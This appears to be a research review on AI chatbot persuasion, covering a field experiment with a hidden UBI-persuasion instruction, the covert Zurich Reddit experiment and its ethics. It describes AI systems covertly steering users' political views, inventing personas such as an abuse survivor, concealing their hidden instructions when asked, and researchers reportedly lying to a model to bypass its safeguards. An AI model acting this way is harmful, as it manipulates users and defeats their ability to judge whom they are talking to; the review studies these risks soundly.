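Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot app, with web search, voice and file uploads like those of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in the summer of 2026, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used a chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences to the new one. Everyone then spent about four weeks getting used to the app by planning trips, checking political claims and doing other small tasks.

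The researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. A stealth group of 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI. The other 632 kept the ordinary chatbot but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to look for conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation and add one or two sentences for or against UBI. It could do this only once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. Another model checked the remarks, and if one in a reply's closing paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted that paragraph. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

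People should be easy to persuade about UBI. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. The researchers measured opinions with three questions, each on a five-point scale. The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion, counting movement towards the chatbot's side as positive.

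| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the share supporting a payment of $1,500 a month (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is only just statistically significant. The researchers' preregistered one-sided test for movement in the intended direction gave a P-value of 0.025, and the ordinary 95 percent confidence interval just touches zero. The seven weekly surveys during the experiment included only one of the three questions, and none detected an effect. The evidence that the effect is small is much stronger, since even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the overt effect.

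### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller distinguished between receiving a political message and accepting it. People must do both for the message to change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026) applies this distinction to chatbots. Most experiments pay people to have the persuasive conversation, so they don't show how many people would receive the message in ordinary use.

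In the field experiment, 40 percent of the stealth group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned UBI. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered UBI, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic questions on the app's home page. They estimate that reaching 60 percent of the group without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

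The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade users on other political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the app, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 percent, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations includes people who never heard an argument, so Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. They used the random assignment for this estimate because people who heard an argument had talked about different things from those who didn't, and probably differed in other ways. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction affected only that additional 51 percent, they account for the entire average effect and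 moved by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 standard deviations. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

This adjustment doubles the stealth effect but leaves it at less than a fifth of the overt one. Lack of exposure therefore explains only part of the tenfold gap. Even people who heard the arguments were persuaded much less than people who had the overt conversation.

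One likely reason is that people in the stealth conversations heard so little about UBI. The sentences that mentioned it contained 54 words in the median stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the median overt one. A passing remark leaves no room for the many factual claims that persuasive chatbots usually make. However, people who had more of these stealth conversations were not persuaded more. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to bring up UBI. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was about the same in both groups.

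Timing probably matters too. People in the overt group answered the questions right after their conversation, while some in the stealth group had last heard an argument weeks earlier, and persuasive effects fade. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after adjusting for exposure. The researchers did not plan this analysis, and it selects people by what they chose to talk about, so the figure is rough. But it suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from when people were surveyed.

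Hiding the chatbot's goal does not seem to explain its small effect on views of UBI. In an earlier test on the same app, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the UBI effect. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after about nine weeks. The test was not preregistered, but it suggests that a hidden instruction can change minds when people have another reason to discuss the topic.

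### The cost to the chatbot's reputation

On five-point scales, people in the stealth group agreed more than the control group that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 points) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (0.13 points) or to keep using it (0.14 points). In standard deviations, the drop in willingness to recommend the chatbot was about three times as large as the increase in agreement about UBI.

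These results are exploratory, and all four barely reached statistical significance after a correction for testing many questions. The evidence from people's behavior was also less clear than the evidence from their answers. The stealth group sent about as many messages as the others and reported trusting the chatbot just as much. But the researchers were paying them to use the app, which may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving.

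Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have trouble persuading its users both strongly and secretly. It could raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, but people would then be more likely to notice. When participants rated how much the chatbot tried to persuade them, the overt conversation scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat, about 12 times the difference for stealth persuasion. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly sending its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. Still, users might put up with some bias from a chatbot that already knows their work and habits, since switching would be inconvenient. Participants in the experiment didn't face that inconvenience, because they could go back to their usual chatbot.

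### Limits in both directions

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose a topic on which people's views are easy to change, paid participants to keep chatting, and suggested economic questions. They expect smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and it had no special training in persuasion. Such training has made some models more persuasive in other experiments. The chatbot also did not draw on biased sources, which could influence people without any change in how it argues. Participants knew they were in a study and had agreed that they might see persuasive information, and a warning about persuasion can weaken it. The chatbot also argued less often and more mildly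 with people who supported UBI. It mentioned UBI to 56 percent of these supporters, whom it was supposed to turn against the policy, compared with 65 percent of the people it was supposed to win over. Its arguments against UBI often began by granting the policy's benefits.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited signed up, and participants were more politically engaged and more often Democrats than voters in the three states overall. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but canceled it because the initial effect was so small, so they didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

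### Reach multiplied by effect

Chen and colleagues used the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to compare the cost of chatbots and campaign advertisements. In one experiment in December 2024, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that remained five weeks later. They then tested how much it would cost to get people to talk to a chatbot.

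Their cheapest method was the survey platform Prolific, where a conversation cost about $2.39. If each conversation raises the chance of support by 5 percentage points, the campaign needs 20 conversations, or about $48, to gain one supporter. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $53 per supporter when they offered people $1 to chat, and $74 when they offered nothing. The published version puts the top of the range at $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

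The researchers estimated that video advertising costs $100 per supporter, at 5 cents per viewing. This figure depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people don't pay close attention. The 12 experts they asked gave a middle estimate of 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest estimate, 1 percent. The middle one would have given about $7 per supporter. The researchers made no such reduction for chatbots, so their figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper, and they list both assumptions as limitations.

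The next table gives an example for a state with 5 million voters. The size of the state, the audience for the video and the number of chatbot users are invented. The other numbers come from the two studies, except in the second row, which is for a hypothetical chatbot twice as persuasive.

| Method | People reached | Effect per person (percentage points) | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement offering $1 to chat with a campaign's chatbot | 44,000 | 5 | 2,200 |
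| The same advertisement with a chatbot twice as persuasive | 44,000 | 10 | 4,400 |
| Video advertisement, lowest expert estimate | 2.5 million | 0.05 | 1,250 |
| Video advertisement, middle expert estimate | 2.5 million | 0.7 | 17,500 |
| Popular chatbot with a hidden instruction | 1 million | 1 | 10,000 |

The campaign's chatbot reaches few people. Showing the advertisement to 8,253 people on Meta led to only 73 conversations of any length, or 0.88 percent. Newer models persuade better, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues found them more persuasive than campaign videos. But doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness gains no more supporters than doubling the number of people who talk to it.

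A company that owns a popular chatbot already has the users, so it doesn't have this problem. The last row uses the field experiment's 1-point effect, which already accounts for users who never hear an argument. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from a loss of 16,000 supporters to a gain of 37,000. It also concerns UBI, on which opinions are easier to change than they are in most elections. Even so, a small effect on a very large audience could decide a close vote, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge.

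### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot is most likely to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked whom or what to vote for. The share was similar on the field experiment's app, where 0.74 percent of conversations were about the midterms.

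These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who discuss an election with a chatbot is larger. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had a 0.51 percent chance of being about an election, about a third of these users would discuss an election at least once. The true share is probably lower, because the same politically interested people start many of these conversations. Such people also tend to have firmer opinions, which makes them harder to persuade.

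The shares of conversations about politics and elections rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Voters usually know little about these contests, so a chatbot's answer could have more influence there than in a Senate race. Averages over the whole year or all contests would hide these differences.

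### The argument that real-world influence lags behind

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Simon therefore expects these difficulties to limit both the harm and the good that persuasive AI can do for the foreseeable future.

The field experiment supports the point about attention. It supports the point about settled views less, since stealth persuasion worked about equally well on people with strong and weak opinions about UBI. But few people care deeply about UBI, so this was a weak test. The small effects of chatbots on support for Trump and Harris fit Simon's argument better.

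Simon's doubts also match older research on the media. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, recalls that sociologists since Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s have found that the media influence most people only indirectly. People mainly adopt the views of those around them, and a few "opinion leaders" in each group follow the news and pass it on. This gives reason to expect small effects on individual users. It also means that a chatbot might influence people who never use it, through friends who do, and an experiment that surveys only users would miss this effect.

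Tadepalli finds almost no AI persuasion in real campaigns. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI had been changing many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

This argument can rule out a huge effect but not a modest one. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. In the illustrative state, the popular chatbot gains 10,000 supporters, or 0.2 percent of voters, which is too small a change to detect when polls are off by four points. The failure of AI-generated advertisements is also weak evidence about conversations, the format in which models have persuaded best.

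### Campaigns that nobody noticed

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from foreign propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT. The first rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and none scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Hundreds of fake accounts also posted in favor of letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

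OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those may be the clumsy ones. The operations in its first report also used models from 2024 or earlier. In the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, anonymous AI accounts did persuade some users, who gave their comments deltas, the forum's marker for a changed view. Linch considers this experiment more realistic than most laboratory studies because its accounts lied, as dangerous persuaders probably will.

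However, people visit r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the experiment largely avoided the problem of getting people's attention. Success there doesn't imply success with people scrolling past an argument they never asked for. The possibility that some campaigns go undetected also isn't evidence that they work. A campaign that changed opinion across a country would have to reach millions of people, which would make it harder to hide.

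### Campaigns that pay for chatbots

Some campaigns now use chatbots openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to find out what voters care about and sometimes to change their minds.

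The few published results suggest that most voters ignore campaign chatbots. Tadepalli, citing CBS, writes that one campaign reported responses from 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would mean 1,700 responses and 170 to 340 long exchanges. These are the campaign's own figures, and they measure engagement, not persuasion. People who reply may already support the candidate. A campaign or vendor could measure persuasion by texting a random half of its list and later surveying both halves, including the people who never replied. Without a test like that, its success stories don't show that the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

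Campaigns also try to influence what ordinary chatbots tell voters about their candidates. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organization that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers. Haines leads a team that built a system called CampSight, so this is also partly a developer's claim. Even if it is right, changing a chatbot's answer does not necessarily change a voter's mind. But this approach avoids the main obstacle in the field experiment, because the voter has already asked about the candidate.

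### When the chatbot itself is biased

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could change what a chatbot tells millions of users by altering its instructions or training. The episode also supports their argument about detection, because users quickly noticed claims that had nothing to do with their questions. A chatbot that slanted only its answers to political questions would be harder to detect. People hear about the attempts that get caught, so Grok's failure doesn't show that subtler changes would fail.

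Years of use might make people easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that familiar chatbots can draw on past conversations to personalize their answers, which could increase trust and therefore persuasion. The research they cite includes *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues of the long-term effects of personalized models. In the field experiment, average trust in the app rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the app and 0.021 among those who didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Four weeks is also short compared with how long many people have used ChatGPT.

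A chatbot can also influence people without being told to persuade them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that ordinary chatbots get facts about voting wrong and recommend candidates. A model that presents one side's arguments more fully than the other's could also influence voters, even if nobody intended it.

The field experiment could not measure this kind of influence. The control group used the same models without the hidden instruction, so any bias already in those models affected both groups and canceled out in the comparison. To detect it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots whose ordinary answers lean in different directions and follow them through an election.

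## Why do ethics readers put consent first?

Many ethics readers hold that covert persuasion research wrongs people even if it changes nobody's mind. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if they learn nothing important from it. By the same reasoning, the Zurich researchers wronged the users of r/ChangeMyView by experimenting on them without asking, even if the AI comments had never earned a delta. The disputes over deleted posts and human baselines concern what the experiment showed about AI, so resolving them wouldn't answer this objection.

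### The Facebook precedent

A similar argument broke out in 2014 over an experiment that had altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 Facebook users to see whether emotions spread online. Nobody had asked the users for their consent, although defenders argued that Facebook's data policy allowed the experiment. Alpert and Adams consider the Zurich experiment worse, because it was more personal and more political, and because it broke Reddit's rules.

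In *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) examined how people argued about the Facebook study. Defenders weighed its benefits against its harms, while critics asked what gave scientists the right to turn other people into research subjects. Puschmann and Bozdag concluded that the controversy was more about this unequal relationship than about the effects of the research. Their sample was not representative, but both kinds of argument reappeared after the Reddit experiment.

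An article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) makes a strong general case for experiments without consent. Companies and governments constantly change how they treat people, usually without testing whether the change helps. If an organization is going to impose some version on everyone anyway, randomly comparing two versions can be more ethical than trusting its intuition. The article uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to the experiment but not to the untested change.

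This defense fits Facebook, which was already deciding what appeared in people's feeds, better than it fits the Zurich researchers. They brought in AI accounts that the forum's rules prohibited, rather than choosing between two existing ways of running the forum. They could reply that other people were probably doing the same, but their own accounts would still not be part of a choice somebody had to make anyway.

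The Facebook study is also part of a longer discussion among researchers who study how people use computers. Their professional body, SIGCHI, set up a research ethics committee in 2016. According to *The Ethics of Consent* (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025), the field has since examined research on online platforms without explicit consent, bots that pose as participants, debriefing after very large experiments, and problems specific to studying Reddit. Most of the ethical questions about the Zurich study were therefore familiar, even though the technology was new.

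### The grounds for objecting

The basic objection is that the researchers didn't ask users for consent. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* traces the principle to the Belmont Report, which a US committee wrote in 1978 in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, where researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated even after a treatment became available. Under the report, people must receive the relevant information, be able to understand it, and agree without undue pressure. The aim is to let people decide what happens to them, so researchers who skip this step take that decision away from them even if the experiment turns out to be harmless.

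Researchers don't have to reveal everything in advance. Trott distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, such as explaining the hypothesis only afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants in their 2026 contests whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but the participants had agreed to be in a study. Users of r/ChangeMyView couldn't decline because they didn't know there was a study.

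Another objection is that researchers need permission from whoever looks after a community. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva and a member of Switzerland's national ethics commission, makes this argument in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, comparing this to asking a school's administration before starting a study there. The forum's moderators say they would have refused permission. One told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, but can't accept anyone actively manipulating members.

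Community permission is harder to justify than individual consent. A few volunteers can't consent on behalf of almost 4 million people, some of whom might have welcomed the experiment. If the same rule covered companies, a platform could veto research into its own conduct. One alternative is to consult users directly, through citizen juries or community advisory boards, as Straub suggests in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*.

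Inventing victims and professionals was a separate wrong. 404 Media found that one account told a made-up story of statutory rape under a post about sexual violence against men, where a real survivor might well have answered. Trott argues that a person who isn't Black shouldn't pretend to be Black to win an argument, and that having a language model do it is no better. Such deception can also wrong people who never read the comments, because it attributes invented opinions to groups they belong to.

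The researchers' instructions were inconsistent about deception. They prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona and describe the persona's past experiences. A false claim to have worked in a shelter is, by any ordinary standard, a lie about a real event.

The personal profiles raise a question of privacy, even though anyone can read a Reddit user's old posts. Someone who mentions a city in one post and a religious holiday in another hasn't agreed to let a stranger combine them into a guess about their ethnicity and use that guess to influence them. Trott suspects that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had consented in order to get around its safeguards. If so, they knew that profiling people without consent was a problem.

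Critics also say the experiment damaged trust. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, argues that the experiment undermined the forum and public confidence in science. The statement adds that companies have used earlier scandals as an excuse to restrict independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users.

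The argument about trust differs from the others because it depends on consequences. If nobody had found out, trust might have survived, but users still would not have consented. There is also little evidence of lasting damage. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated, and the announcement drew about 1,500 comments, but nobody has shown that people left the forum or became less willing to change their minds there. Some of the mistrust may be justified, since the experiment showed that users can't safely assume every commenter is human.

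Several of the most prominent critics also work together. Zimmer co-wrote both the coalition's statement and the SIGCHI committee's article, and Fiesler and Gilbert were the two researchers whose criticism Retraction Watch quoted. Their agreement shows what specialists in online research ethics think, but it doesn't show how common that view is among researchers in general.

### Hurst's tests

Research ethics allows some studies without consent. Hurst describes four conditions she would check as a member of an ethics committee: the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth the loss of consent, and the researchers tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* sets similar conditions for the university's researchers, and also requires that waiving consent not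 harm participants' rights or welfare.

Hurst counts a risk as low only if it is the kind people face in daily life. The University of Zurich called the risks of the experiment minimal. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably exceeded that level of risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. This reason is disputable, since people do describe such events on Reddit, and some of them may be lying. But users who expect an occasional liar haven't accepted the risk that a university experiment will deceive them. Whether the risk is low also depends on the comment. A reply about tax policy that cited two studies would probably qualify, but a comment from the invented abuse victim would not.

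Whether researchers could have used another method depends on what they wanted to find out. They can use volunteers to test whether models persuade people, or whether personal data makes the models more persuasive. Studying how an online community responds to AI accounts it doesn't know about is much harder to do with volunteers.

The value of the knowledge depends on how important the topic is and how well the study is designed. The Zurich researchers chose an important topic, but their comparison with human commenters was weak. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception. She also said the case shows why researchers need to consider social as well as scientific value and involve the communities they study. Although a committee can't know the results in advance, it can ask whether the design can answer the question.

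The experiment clearly failed the debriefing test. The researchers told the moderators, and most users learned of the experiment from the moderators' announcement more than a month later. By then the researchers had analyzed the data and written a draft, so nobody could have withdrawn their data before the analysis.

Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let users opt out. Since the moderators would have refused, the experiment could not have gone ahead on that forum. But she admits that she is judging in hindsight and might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee can apply a list of tests well only if it understands the system it is reviewing. For a language model, it should know what the prompt permits and see a sample of what the model writes.

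### The researchers' defense

The researchers argued that the danger was too important to leave unmeasured. People who run covert influence campaigns don't ask for consent or publish their results, so without independent research the public would learn how well such campaigns work only after they had caused harm. They also chose a forum whose users ask for opposing arguments. The researchers' accounts posted 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 comments made there each day.

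Their main scientific argument was that asking for consent would have spoiled the measurement. They told the forum's users that earlier studies took place in "highly artificial environments", often with paid participants, and could not show how people behave when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them. Experiments by Orchinik and Rand give this argument some support. A short warning that models can be instructed to persuade cut opinion change by about half. If awareness matters that much, studies that tell people what to expect may underestimate what a covert campaign could achieve.

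But r/ChangeMyView is an odd place to study people who are unaware of persuasion, because everyone who posts there asks others to try to change their mind. The researchers hid only that the persuader was an AI, and telling people this has made little difference in most experiments that measured changes of opinion. A labeled bot might therefore have produced similar results, although users of a forum for human debate might have ignored or reported it. The invented life stories would also have lost most of their persuasive effect if readers had known an AI wrote them.

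The need for secrecy can't justify everything the researchers did, either. They could have hidden that an AI wrote the comments without letting it claim to be a rape survivor. They could have prohibited claims of personal experience and still tested whether its arguments worked. They also didn't need to profile users to find out whether covert AI comments persuade, since the comments written without profiles did almost as well.

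Trott shares the researchers' worry about fake people online but thinks their defense undermines itself, because it cites the danger of AI persuasion to justify the experiment while assuming that the persuasion in the experiment was harmless. Trott adds that the difficulty of running a realistic study with consent doesn't make the study worth running without it.

The researchers could reply to the point about harm that a small dose of something dangerous can be safe. Medical researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers in "challenge trials" to test vaccines. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies the rules for these trials to online research. The rules require researchers to use the lowest dose that works, show that no alternative exists, consult the public and protect third parties. A few comments a day in a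 busy forum might count as a low dose. But challenge trials also require informed consent and the right to withdraw at any time, so the comparison counts against the researchers on consent, even if it helps them on risk.

Sen and colleagues compare the Reddit case with one from 2021, when researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice. In both cases, the researchers wanted to expose a real weakness and didn't tell the people they were testing. Protecting third parties also matters in both cases, because faulty code can reach people who never reviewed it, and many more people read a Reddit thread than post in it.

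### Studies that asked first

The moderators rejected the claim that secrecy was necessary, pointing out that researchers had already studied manipulation by language models extensively (Willison). The table compares five studies that didn't experiment on unsuspecting people.

| Study | What participants knew | What it loses in realism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test using posts from r/ChangeMyView | They were evaluating arguments | Nobody's own opinion was under discussion |
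| Vuk and colleagues' discussion bot | They were in a study, and some saw that the bot was an AI | A ten-minute chat on one set topic, with no measure of persuasion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' contests | They were in a study, but not whether their partner was human | Paid conversations on topics the researchers supplied |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | They were in a study, but not that the model had a hidden incentive | Only mild, legal scenarios |
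| Velez and colleagues' field experiment | They were in a study and might see persuasive information, but not its aim | Paid use of an app built for the study, by people who might be on guard |

OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum and, according to Alpert and Adams, recruited testers to evaluate the posts. This deceives no one, but testers can judge an argument strong without changing their minds, and may never have held the opinion it attacks. OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to use its content, but the people who wrote the posts did not individually consent to this use.

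Another group at the University of Zurich tested an openly labeled bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025). In two experiments, 4,397 people discussed in groups of four or five whether health care should use AI. The bot looked for arguments that nobody had raised and introduced one after two, five and eight minutes. In the second experiment, groups without the bot mentioned an average of 15.4 different arguments, compared with 17.4 in groups with a bot called "Moderator" and 16.6 in groups with an "AI Moderator". The difference between the two kinds of moderator was not significant, though the AI label could still have made the bot slightly less effective. The experiment shows that a bot can affect a discussion without hiding what it is, but it doesn't show whether the bot can change anyone's opinion.

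*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) shows how much researchers can study with consent. Participants agreed to be studied but didn't know that the model they talked to had a hidden incentive. At the end, the researchers revealed the incentive and explained that they were studying covert influence. They call this authorized deception. To keep the risk low, they excluded topics such as self-harm, so their results may not apply to the conversations in which manipulation would do the most damage.

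The 2026 field experiment came closest to ordinary life. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, but not that the chatbot would argue about universal basic income. Participants then used the chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks. The researchers received alerts about unsafe conversations so that they could respond, a safeguard that a hidden campaign would probably lack. But the study shows that researchers can measure covert persuasion over a long period among people who have agreed to take part.

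None of these designs reproduces a stranger's account in a public forum, which was the situation the Zurich researchers wanted to study. A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's article suggests a compromise, based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. Researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept some deceptive posts at an unannounced time. Members would be more suspicious for a while, and the most suspicious might leave, so the results would probably understate the effect on an unprepared community. If the members refused, the researchers would have to look elsewhere.

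### Another Reddit experiment without consent

The outrage over the Zurich study left open what researchers may do. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran on Reddit from April 2025, the month the Zurich study became public, to January 2026. The researchers selected recent, uncontroversial posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users and randomly assigned each one a kind of small award or none. Some awards came from an account that called itself a bot and others from an account that appeared human. Messages praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or said that the post had won a lottery. The sample contained 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing.

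The researchers had ethical approval from the London School of Economics but did not obtain informed consent. They acknowledge "a mild form of deception", since the supposedly human account was automated and the praise had nothing to do with what the recipient had written. They took more care over risk than the Zurich researchers, avoiding forums about politics and mental health and using GPT-4 to screen out sensitive posts. They decided against messaging participants afterwards, because people would be unlikely to remember the award, and planned instead a single public post that many recipients will probably never see.

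The awards had little or no effect on how much people posted, so the experiment comes close to the hypothetical null result in the consent argument. Someone who judges research by its harm would probably have little objection to an undeserved compliment and an award worth a dollar, but someone who insists on consent would say that the researchers still wronged the recipients, if only slightly. Oda and colleagues take both views seriously. They write that collecting more data would be ethically problematic because the awards don't seem to benefit anyone, and they call for transparent labels on bots.

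Long before chatbots, members of British ethics committees differed considerably in how they viewed consent and risk in social media studies, as Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018) found in *From “a Fair Game” to “a Form of Covert Research”*. In a survey of users that Straub describes, nearly 40 percent valued transparency above every other feature of a social media experiment, including its purpose, and many found the use of bots ethically troubling. Such surveys may miss the strongest objections, because the people whom research harms most are the least likely to take part in it, as Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) point out in *Unexpected expectations*.

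### From experiments to products

Ethics readers also raise many of the same objections to the chatbots that companies and campaigns use on the public. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research thinks it likely that companies are running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists face. It gives no count, and outsiders would struggle to make one. It wants laws that require transparency about experiments on the public, whether run by a scientist, a company or "some random person with a large language model".

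A user's acceptance of a company's terms of service is a poor substitute for informed consent. The terms may permit almost anything, few people read them, and someone who needs the service for work may have little choice. Under the Belmont Report, consent requires information, understanding and the freedom to refuse, and the user may lack all three.

Alpert and Adams connect disclosure to autonomy. They argue that people can ask a human persuader about their motives and decide whether to trust them, but can't do this with a program. This overstates the difference, since anonymous people online also lie about their motives. But asking a chatbot about its purpose may not help. In an unplanned analysis of simulated exchanges, Velez and colleagues found that one of their models did not reveal its hidden instructions when asked about them. By Alpert and Adams's argument, people are entitled to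 know that they are talking to an AI and what its operator wants, even though labels have done little to make messages less persuasive.

The operator's interests matter as well. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because AI companies might have a reason to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a nonprofit that studies the policy. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used ChatGPT to promote it. But a company that did so would be influencing a public debate it has a stake in, through an assistant that people consult for other reasons. Critics who objected to the unequal relationship in the Facebook study would object to this relationship too, even if it changed few opinions.

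### Ethics scholars on capability

Readers who put consent first still pay attention to what the technology can do. Trott thinks language models may be especially good at writing persuasive text, and calls fake people online "a real and pressing problem". Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed the tactics of the Zurich comments in detail and want future guidelines to ban identity impersonation in forums for debate. MacGregor, the moderator who felt violated, said the researchers were right about "the existential challenges of AI" but studied them in the wrong way.

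Other critics doubt the claims about capability. Alpert and Adams call the experiment methodologically weak. But they also compare language models to a new virus in a community without immunity, and describe them as the next phase of the threat from organized disinformation. These views are compatible because a flawed study can exaggerate a real danger.

### What consent leaves open about scale

A single deceptive comment posted without consent violates a consent requirement, just as a million would. The requirement is therefore useful to an ethics committee, which has to approve or reject a particular study, but less useful to a government deciding which systems deserve most of its attention. It can't be used to predict whether next year's models will be more persuasive, or how much a covert campaign would change an election. It also mainly constrains people who are willing to follow rules.

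Applying Hurst's tests also requires some of this information. The more persuasive models are, the more risk a covert experiment poses to participants, but the more valuable its findings are. A committee can't weigh that risk against that value without measurements of how persuasive models are.

A system that does better on consent can also have a larger effect on opinions. In the field experiment, the openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments. An operator who announces that a chatbot will try to persuade people, and lets it talk only to those who agree, meets most of ethics readers' demands. With enough willing users, that operator could still change far more minds than one who hides the attempt.

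## Why do safety readers put the capability trend first?

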